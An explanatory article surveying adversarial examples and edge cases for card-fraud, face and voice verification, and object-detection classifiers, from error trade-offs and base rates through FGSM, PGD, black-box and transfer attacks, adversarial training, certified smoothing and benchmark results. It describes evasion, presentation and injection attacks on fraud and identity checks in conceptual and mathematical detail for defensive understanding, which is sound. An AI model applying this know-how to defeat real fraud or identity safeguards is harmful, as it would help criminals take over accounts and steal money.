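# Adversarial Examples and Edge-Case Stress Tests for Fraud, Biometric and Image Classifiers

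## What these classifiers do and the ways they fail

A classifier is a computer model that assigns inputs to categories. Banks use classifiers to separate fraudulent card payments from honest ones, identity services use them to check that a selfie shows the person in a passport photo, and carmakers use them to find stop signs in camera images. All classifiers make some mistakes on ordinary inputs, but adversarial examples and edge cases cause far more trouble. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or created to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign. An edge case is a rare or difficult input that arises without an attacker, such as a face in near darkness. Engineers look for both with stress tests, which use inputs likely to make the system fail.

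The study of deliberate attacks is older than the current AI boom. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, traces it to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on getting spam past simple email filters (NIST, 2025). The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples against neural networks. By July 2024, NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on the wider subject since 2021.

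### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

In most of these systems, the model produces a score and the system compares it with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes. A bank might decline every payment that scores above 0.90 for fraud risk. It would then decline a payment at 0.92 but allow one at 0.88, although the model rates the two almost the same. In face and voice matching, the score measures similarity, so a high score lets a person in.

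The system can raise a false alarm, as when a bank blocks an honest payment, or it can miss a fraud. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fraud through, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a better model or better input data can reduce both errors at once. A vendor can bring either error rate to zero by setting the threshold at an extreme, so a reader learns very little from one rate alone.

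Biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies or voices, has its own terms for the same two errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system declares a match. A false non-match is a failure to recognise the right person.

### A card payment

When someone types a card number into a shop's website, the shop's bank sends the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which sends it on to the bank that issued the card. Paul Fabara, Visa's chief risk and client services officer, writes in *Security at network scale* (2026) that before the issuing bank authorises the payment, a Visa model checks it against more than 400 risk factors and produces a score within milliseconds. Banks add their own fraud models on top of that score. Visa explained in 2019 that the issuing bank decides whether to approve the payment, decline it or flag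 it for a follow-up with the customer. Visa later retrains its model on data that includes confirmed frauds.

There are too many payments for people to judge each one. Mastercard reports that its network routed 174 billion transactions in 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence* page) and that one of its products takes 125 milliseconds to produce a score (*Risk management* page). Banks and merchants overwhelmingly leave the screening to machine learning, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for attacks on fraud models. Many of the models are gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of a large number of small flowcharts, each a few questions deep.

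When a fraud classifier raises a false alarm, a legitimate purchase is declined. The shopper may give up or use a competitor's card. PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* cites a study in which 51% of cardholders who had suffered a false decline used another card. Who bears the loss from a missed fraud depends on the country. UK customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, FF News reported from industry figures for 2025. In the European Economic Area, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EBA and ECB, the EU's banking regulator and central bank. The customers' share was as low as 12% in some countries and above 87% in others.

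*Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, states that British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted, which implies that about £720 million got through. This is a rough success rate for all the banks' defences, including passwords, one-time codes and alert staff as well as classifiers, so it cannot serve as a detection rate for any model. It also excludes frauds in which a criminal talks the customer into making the payment. These frauds are hard for a classifier to detect because the right person is using the right device. They help to explain why total losses reached £1.28 billion.

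### Why most fraud alerts are false

Because fraud is rare, a detector with respectable error rates can still flag far more honest payments than frauds. One widely used public dataset, which Zeng and colleagues include in their tests, holds 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are frauds. In 100,000 payments with that share of fraud, a detector that catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments would catch about 136 frauds and flag about 1,000 honest payments.

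- There are 170 frauds, and the detector flags 136 of them.
- There are 99,830 honest payments, and it flags about 998 of them.
- Of the 1,134 alerts, 136 are real, which is 12%.

The general formula, with *p* for the share of frauds, *d* for the share of frauds caught and *f* for the share of honest payments flagged, is:

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the term with *f* dominates. For half the alerts in the example to be real, the bank would have to cut its false alarms from 1% of honest payments to about 0.14% while still catching 80% of the frauds.

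Real payment streams are harder still. The EBA and ECB counted 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion card payments in 2024, or 0.015%. At that rate, only about 1.2% of the same detector's alerts would be real fraud. For remote payments, mostly online purchases, the fraud rate was 0.068%, and about 5% of alerts would be real fraud. Both estimates of real alerts are somewhat too low, because the official figures count only frauds that went through, while a detector also encounters attempts that the bank stops.

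The same example shows why accuracy is a poor measure for fraud detection. A detector that approves every payment is right 99.83% of the time on this data. The one that catches 80% of the frauds is right about 99.0% of the time, so it scores worse. Zeng and colleagues instead use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks the rare frauds above the legitimate payments.

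### A selfie and an identity document

A customer who opens a bank account on a phone usually photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study from a US testing laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security, describes the three checks that follow. Software examines the image of the document for signs of forgery. A face recognition model compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which companies often call a liveness check, looks for signs that the camera was pointing at something other than a live face. Some versions of PAD ask the user to blink or turn their head, and others use the picture alone. Banks and social media companies use the whole procedure when people open accounts, and governments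 use it when people apply for services.

An honest applicant has to pass all three checks. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of genuine users, independently of the others, about 3% of honest applicants would fail at least one. They would then have to try again, wait for staff to review the case, or go to a branch. If the checks wrongly accept a criminal, the criminal gets an account in someone else's name. Test laboratories report the liveness check's two error rates as APCER (attacks accepted as genuine) and BPCER (genuine users rejected as attacks).

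An attacker can present a false face to this system in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fake media directly into the software behind it. The difference matters for testing because a liveness check that is good at spotting the edge of a sheet of paper may miss injected media, which involves no paper. A foreword to the UK Finance report, written by two companies that sell fraud detection, lists "selfie injections" among the methods that criminals now use to get past identity checks, but gives no count.

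### A caller

Voice verification replaces the security questions at the start of a call to a bank or a government office. In 2019, HSBC UK customers got access to their accounts by entering their account details and saying "My voice is my password." The account details show who the caller claims to be, so the system only has to compare the caller's voice with one stored voiceprint, a numerical summary of how that person speaks. The Australian Tax Office's system compares 140 characteristics of the caller's speech with the voiceprint and produces a confidence score, according to Biometric Update's 2018 article *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. Australian Government Architecture's catalogue entry *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* describes the office's use of voice verification by phone and in its app.

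When the system fails to recognise a genuine caller, the agent falls back on passwords and questions, and the call takes longer. When it accepts an impostor, the impostor gains access to the account, and staff may be less suspicious than usual because the caller has passed a biometric check.

It is hard to say how many people depend on these systems in 2026. HSBC UK (2021) reported 2.8 million active users, up from 1.6 million two years earlier, but that was before convincing voice clones became cheap. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are now rethinking how much to rely on biometrics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised concerns about this reliance at a Federal Reserve conference in 2025. By August 2026, the ABA Banking Journal (2026), an American banking industry magazine, treated synthetic-voice attacks as a given. It wrote that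 the practical question for many banks is how well they can tell genuine callers from generated ones under everyday phone conditions.

### A camera frame

Object detectors search a picture for things of interest. Carmakers build them into driver assistance and self-driving systems to find signs, pedestrians and other vehicles. Some schools and other public buildings use them to find guns in security camera video. For each frame, the detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, and the system keeps the boxes whose scores exceed the threshold. In a car, the braking and steering software acts on the remaining boxes. A gun detector's alert normally goes to a person who looks at the image and decides whether to call the police.

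If a car's detector misses a stop sign, the car may drive through a junction. If it reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car may brake hard in front of traffic. A gun detector that misses a gun gives no warning, and one that mistakes a harmless object for a gun can send armed officers towards the person holding it. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million frames a day, so even one false detection per million frames would mean two or three false alarms per camera every day. Designers can cut that number by requiring an object to appear in several frames in a row, but this delays the alert.

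In all four systems, the classifier is one part of a longer chain, and errors pass from one part to the next. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If an early model failed to stop an invalid input, later models processed data they weren't built to handle. Making each model more accurate does not fix this problem, and testing one model on its own does not reveal it.

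### Accidents and attacks

Snow or a sticker on a stop sign can cause an image classifier to make the same mistake. The snow is an edge case, while a sticker designed to cause the mistake is an adversarial example. This difference in cause determines what evidence we can use to estimate how often each failure happens. An engineer can estimate the frequency of snow from weather records. Nobody can estimate the frequency of stickers this way, because it depends on whether someone has a reason to make them, and people will copy a sticker that works.

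Edge cases can cause many errors even when nobody is attacking the classifier. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial liveness checks on genuine users and set a limit of 3% on wrongful rejections. Seven of the nine stayed within that limit in office lighting, but only one did in low light. Attackers can also exploit edge cases. For example, a burglar who knows that a camera's detector fails in the dark can come at night.

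In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished classifier but leaves the model alone. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the data or labels the model learns from, for example by getting fraudulent payments recorded as honest ones in the training data. NIST treats the two separately because they require different access and different defences. Success rates for poisoning are weak evidence of how easily someone can evade a soundly trained model. NIST leaves out ordinary errors that no attacker caused, which is one reason why research on attacks and research on edge cases have developed rather separately.

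### What attackers want, know and may change

Most attacks on face, voice and image classifiers have one of four goals: to impersonate a particular person, to avoid recognition, to hide an object from a detector, or to make a detector report an object that does not exist. Impersonation is usually harder than avoiding recognition, because an attacker trying to get into a victim's account must push the score for that one victim above the threshold, while a person hiding from a watch list succeeds with any result except the correct one. A fraudster's goal is similar to hiding an object, since the fraudulent payment has to pass as an honest one.

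The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate which changes to an input will move the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. The output may be a full score, which shows whether each try came closer, or only a yes or no. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can easily send that many to an online image service, but a caller who fails voice verification a dozen times will have attracted attention. In its purest form, a transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one, which it quite often does.

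White-box results measure vulnerability to a worst-case attacker and should not be read as forecasts of how often real attacks will succeed. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers with complete knowledge of the software and the model seldom succeeded on the first attempt, which is a good argument for locking people out after a few failures. Tests against weak attackers, by contrast, can make a defence look stronger than it is. NIST notes a history of published defences that did well in their own tests and then failed against stronger attacks. The usual remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence to beat it.

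Researchers also have to decide how much the attacker may change. A perturbation budget sets that limit. If *x* is the original input and *x′* the altered one, the rule usually takes the form

‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for some measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the budget. One common measure looks at the largest single change, so that with a budget of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every pixel of a photo but none by more than 8. Another adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root, which allows a large change in one place if the rest stays nearly still. A success rate means little without its budget, because an attacker with an unlimited one could replace the whole picture.

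Limits on the size of changes make experiments comparable, but criminals don't follow them. Evtimov and colleagues argue that most attackers of deployed systems have no means of making tiny adjustments to pixels and no reason to restrict themselves to small changes. They consider cruder methods more likely and just as hard to stop. In one study they cite, researchers projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around a road and made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. In payment data, attackers can change only some fields. Zeng and colleagues point out that a fraudster can choose the amount of a purchase but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. A negative amount would fail a validity check before it reached the model. An attack on a fraud model is realistic only if the attacker could have made the changes and the altered record is still valid.

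### Why average accuracy does not predict these failures

The accuracy in a product brochure is an average over a test set, so each type of input counts in proportion to how often it appears there. From their tests, Howard and colleagues modelled a typical liveness check that wrongly rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light and 5.4% in low light. If one selfie in twenty came from a dark room, the overall rate would be 1.6%, close to the office-light figure, but genuine users in dark rooms would still be rejected 5.4% of the time.

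An average error rate doesn't predict how often a classifier will fail against an attacker. If a face recognition system is wrong on one comparison in 100,000, honest users will run into errors at about that rate. An attacker searches for an input that works and can reuse it until someone notices. That input may also be unlike anything in the test set, such as a face behind specially printed glasses, and then the measured error rate gives no information about how the system will handle it.

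A company can respond by measuring accuracy under attack, which researchers call robust accuracy. This is an improvement, but a classifier that scores 60% against one attack could score far lower against the next. Evtimov and colleagues object that such a benchmark fixes the attacker's abilities in advance, and they point to defences with high robust accuracy that attackers repeatedly beat once they knew how the defences worked.

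## Why small changes can flip a decision

### How tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier that shows the problem is a linear one. It multiplies each feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who may change every feature by at most ε does best to raise the features with positive weights by ε and lower the features with negative weights by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

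shift = ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|) = ε*mn*

where *n* is the number of features and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the limit on each change stays the same however many features there are, while the shift grows with their number.

If a model has 1,000 features with an average weight of 0.05, an attack that changes each feature by at most ε = 0.1 can shift the model's raw score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. Many classifiers convert this score *s*, called a logit, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Lowering the logit by 5, from 3 to −2, reduces the probability from 0.95 to 0.12.

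Random changes of the same size would have very little effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05 and each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore handle grainy images well and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of deliberately altered digits.

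The same researchers tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. They used an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read.

### Following the gradient

A neural network is not linear, so it has no single list of weights that tells the attacker which way to push each feature. The gradient does that job instead. It is a list of numbers that show how fast the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, would rise if each feature increased slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

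*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the input, *y* its true label, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss. The attacker runs the input through the network, calculates the gradient, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves each feature by ε in the direction of its sign. This is exactly the best attack on a linear two-class model. It is also quite a good approximation of the best attack on a network, since a network in the same experiments misclassified 89% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 98% in its wrong answers.

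One large step can miss, because the gradient may point elsewhere by the time the attacker has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many small steps:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that puts the input back inside the budget.

1. The attacker starts at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. They calculate the gradient there and move every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
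3. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, they move it back to the limit.
4. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, and sometimes start again from other random points and keep the best result.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, in steps of 2. One of their hardened networks classified 56% of images correctly after the single-step attack but 46% after 20 steps of PGD, so testing with the single-step attack alone would have overstated its robustness by ten percentage points.

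They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They observed this only in the networks they tried, and they accepted that PGD could miss a few points with much higher loss.

### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who can only use a service from outside cannot calculate its gradient. If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each feature up and down and comparing the two scores. Testing each feature separately takes two queries per feature, or about 300,000 for a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels. NIST describes attacks that need fewer than 1,000 queries, so those methods must use queries much more efficiently.

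An attacker can search at random instead of using the gradient. The Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the score in the attacker's favour. If the service returns only a yes or no, the attacker can start with an input that already gets the answer they want and move it towards the original in small steps, undoing any step that changes the answer. This usually takes more queries than a search guided by scores.

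Random search also works on the decision trees that many banks use to detect fraud. Gradient methods fail on them because a small change to a feature usually doesn't change the answer to any question in a tree, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The other route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker gathers data for the same task, trains a substitute model and runs PGD against that model.

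### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the direction of the change. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in another. To test this, they made adversarial digits with a neural network and gave them to a simple linear model. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time. For a very different kind of model, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54%. The researchers concluded that shared linear behaviour explains much of transfer but not all of it. Combining models helped little, since a group of twelve networks misclassified 88% of altered digits even when the attack targeted only one of them.

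Those models had all learned from the same dataset, which favors the attacker. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They collected photos from Bing and from Google for three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), trained 72 models of three designs on different mixes of the classes, and ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks did much worse when the substitute and target models had different designs. Simple edits, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, beat the mathematical attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task.

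The mix of classes in the training data also affected how easily an attack worked. When the target had learned from four photos of women for every photo of a man, an attacker could easily get men classified as women, but getting women classified as men was very hard. Fraud classifiers may have a similar weakness, because fraud is rare and a fraudster wants it classified as the more common legitimate activity. However, an experiment on photos is only weak evidence about payments.

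### Training on attacks

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack a model while they train it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, from the set *S* of permitted changes, that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the engineer chooses parameters θ that keep even this worst-case loss low. In practice, for each batch of training images, the engineer runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. With seven PGD steps per batch, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

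The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with their single-step method and cut the error rate on altered digits from 89% to 18%, but they tested only with that same attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large budgets, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked better if the network was big enough, but small networks put every image in the same class.

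Even then, the training covers only the changes in *S*. A network that has learned to withstand small changes in brightness may still fail if someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

### The price in accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95% of unaltered images after normal training and 87% after adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some tasks no training method can avoid such a loss.

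The proof uses an invented task with two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, such as 95%. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1. With η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 2η, or 0.06, toward the wrong class, the mean of each weak feature moves from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time.

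The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is at most *e*, then its accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

*e* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. These limits hold however much training data is used, because most attacked inputs look exactly like ordinary inputs from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. Such inputs make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 1% error can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must give the attacker's preferred answer on at least four fifths of the matching attacked inputs.

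Real tasks may not meet the theorem's conditions, which are a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker who can reverse all the weak ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured four standard image datasets and found the classes too far apart for these conditions to hold. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers are usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031. They also proved that if classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member makes no mistakes on any input altered by less than *r*.

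Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, but an engineer only ever has a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for some tasks a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one is hard to learn from data. For photos, then, the loss of accuracy probably reflects the limits of current training more than the images themselves. For fraud, the data may be the limit, because a stolen card can produce a payment whose recorded details match those of an honest one, leaving no gap between the classes.

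Engineers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error under attack into its ordinary error and a boundary error. The boundary error comes from inputs that the model classifies correctly but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets engineers accept more of one error to reduce the other.

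### A guaranteed radius

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack will fail. People want such a proof because earlier defences have been broken, as NIST's history describes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, for a method that works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

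Suppose the base classifier gives the leading answer on a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half. Then the system's answer stays the same for every change to the input whose length is less than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.64 when *p* = 0.9 and 1.16 when *p* = 0.99.

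The proof works because the noisy copies of the original input overlap heavily with those of the altered input, which limits how differently the base classifier can treat the two sets. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst base classifier is a linear one with a boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of length 0.5 would reduce the leading answer's share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The share would fall to 50% only at a length of 0.64.

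Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates a conservative lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was false. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Using fewer copies is faster but lowers the largest radius the system can guarantee. Even if all 100 copies in a sample of 100 agree, the radius at the same level of confidence is only 1.5σ.

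These guarantees are also rather small. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels out of 255 to one colour value of one pixel. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 photo by 8 levels, a common budget, gives a length of about 12, far outside the guarantee. The guarantee is also only that the answer will not change, so if the system is wrong about the original photo, it stays wrong throughout the radius. With a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images, using a model that was right on 67% of unaltered ones.

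An attacker may not need to cause a wrong answer. The version of the system used in everyday practice abstains when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force it to abstain often. In an identity check, each abstention could give staff another case to review.

### What causes adversarial examples

The linear argument proves that small changes can add up, but it may not describe what happens inside real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument on networks built from many linear pieces. If the argument fully explained adversarial examples, an input and its adversarial version would usually lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction.

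The best-known alternative explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the class. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, where *y* is again +1 or −1. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Normal training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, and attackers exploit the ones that are not robust.

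"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network put it in a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these relabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. The alterations, though invisible to people, must have contained patterns that help identify the real classes.

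Some visible cat-like detail might have slipped into the altered pictures, so the researchers ran a second version in which every class had a fixed wrong label. All dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. Visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new network was still right 44% of the time. This account also explains transfer, since different models trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile features.

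*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in any deep sense. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only these features. On one dataset, networks that learned from labels kept 65% of their normal accuracy, while networks that learned without labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, kept 7%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 78%. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts that depend on how a model learns. This is a fair criticism of the word "features", but a bank's or carmaker's classifier that learned from labels may still rely on these shortcuts.

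Another objection is that some adversarial examples use no such features, which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a way to tell the two kinds apart. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' answers. If it did, the attack had probably used features that all the copies had learned, and if not, it had exploited a bug in one network. When attacks were limited to very small changes to the image, many exploited bugs, while larger limits mostly produced attacks on shared features. When the researchers cropped, flipped or slightly rotated images made to exploit bugs, the network went back to the correct answer 86% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the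 time. A second model or a random crop may therefore stop attacks that exploit bugs but will do little against those that use shared features.

Another explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Normally few features are active at once and the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate many together so that the small overlaps add up, as small input changes do in the linear argument. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models drop fragile features and have less overlap, which fits both this account and that of Ilyas and colleagues.

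Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", including images that look like noise to people. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, while real photos of one class vary in only about 20. A set that large passes close to every image, so a dog photo is never far from an image the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, which fits the explanation. But this is a correlation, and training for robustness might shrink the sets without their size being the cause of the robustness.

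These explanations are largely compatible, and none of them covers every case. The data account may also explain some errors on edge cases. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' mistakes to fragile features. If that is right, some accidental errors and some successful attacks have the same cause, and one defence could reduce both.

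### What the theory leaves out

This theory assumes a defined set of permitted changes, so it does not cover attackers who make other changes. The number of successful attacks on a real system is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. The theory does not predict the number of attempts, and it helps estimate the share that succeed only if real attackers have the knowledge and limits that the researcher assumed. Alecci and colleagues point out that attackers usually cannot know how closely their substitute model matches the target. They also list attacks on deployed services that did not require gradients, including typing errors that got past filters for abusive language, invisible characters hidden in text, and ordinary photo filters that hid pornography from detectors.

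## Digital experiments on image classifiers

In most published tests of adversarial examples, researchers change the pixel values in stored photos and pass the files directly to a classifier whose parameters they know. No camera or lighting conditions alter the images, so the model receives every change exactly as calculated. The researchers also choose the images, the perturbation budget and the number of attempts.

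With this much control, researchers can prove that a weakness exists by finding one altered image within the budget that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone can check the result. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have worked. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy.

The results of these experiments apply most directly when an attacker can submit an image file, for example by uploading it to a website or injecting it into an identity check. They reveal little about attacks through a camera, because a printed photo seen at an angle can differ from the original file by far more than 8 brightness levels, which may erase the calculated changes. Researchers carry out these attacks themselves, so the experiments also cannot show how many criminals would attempt them.

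### How RobustBench measures accuracy under attack

Research groups used to test their own defences with different attacks, so the results were hard to compare and often too favourable. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking that puts all entries through the same test. It lists each model's accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and its accuracy under attacks within a fixed budget (robust accuracy).

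AutoAttack tests a model with four attacks and has no settings to adjust. Three use gradients, and the fourth, the Square Attack, needs only the model's scores. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

In a small example, Croce and colleagues run two of the four attacks against a 2019 network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of the images (92%) correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those 46, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 images, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD on the same images. The network's robust accuracy on the full test is 59.5%, so a sample of 50 images gives only a rough estimate.

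According to the abstract of *RobustBench*, a large-scale re-evaluation of published defences with AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For example, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% for a CIFAR-10 network in 2020, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4%.

The ranking accepts a model only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not run an optimisation loop, a repeated search for a better version of the image, before it answers. Croce and colleagues found that defences outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, though they recognise that methods with proven guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, are different. The rules make the test more reliable, but a company that wants to protect its classifier with random noise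 will learn little from the ranking.

### The best results and their price

In spring 2026, Croce and colleagues' tables included these results:

| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels out of 255 | Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels out of 255 | Most robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels out of 255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
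| ImageNet, 4 levels out of 255 | ResNet-50 hardened in 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels out of 255 | Most robust network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

With budgets this small, most photos look unchanged to a person, yet the attacks make the undefended networks misclassify every test image. Hardening helps a great deal, but attacks still succeed on 21% of the images that the best CIFAR-10 network would otherwise classify correctly, and on 24% for the best ImageNet network.

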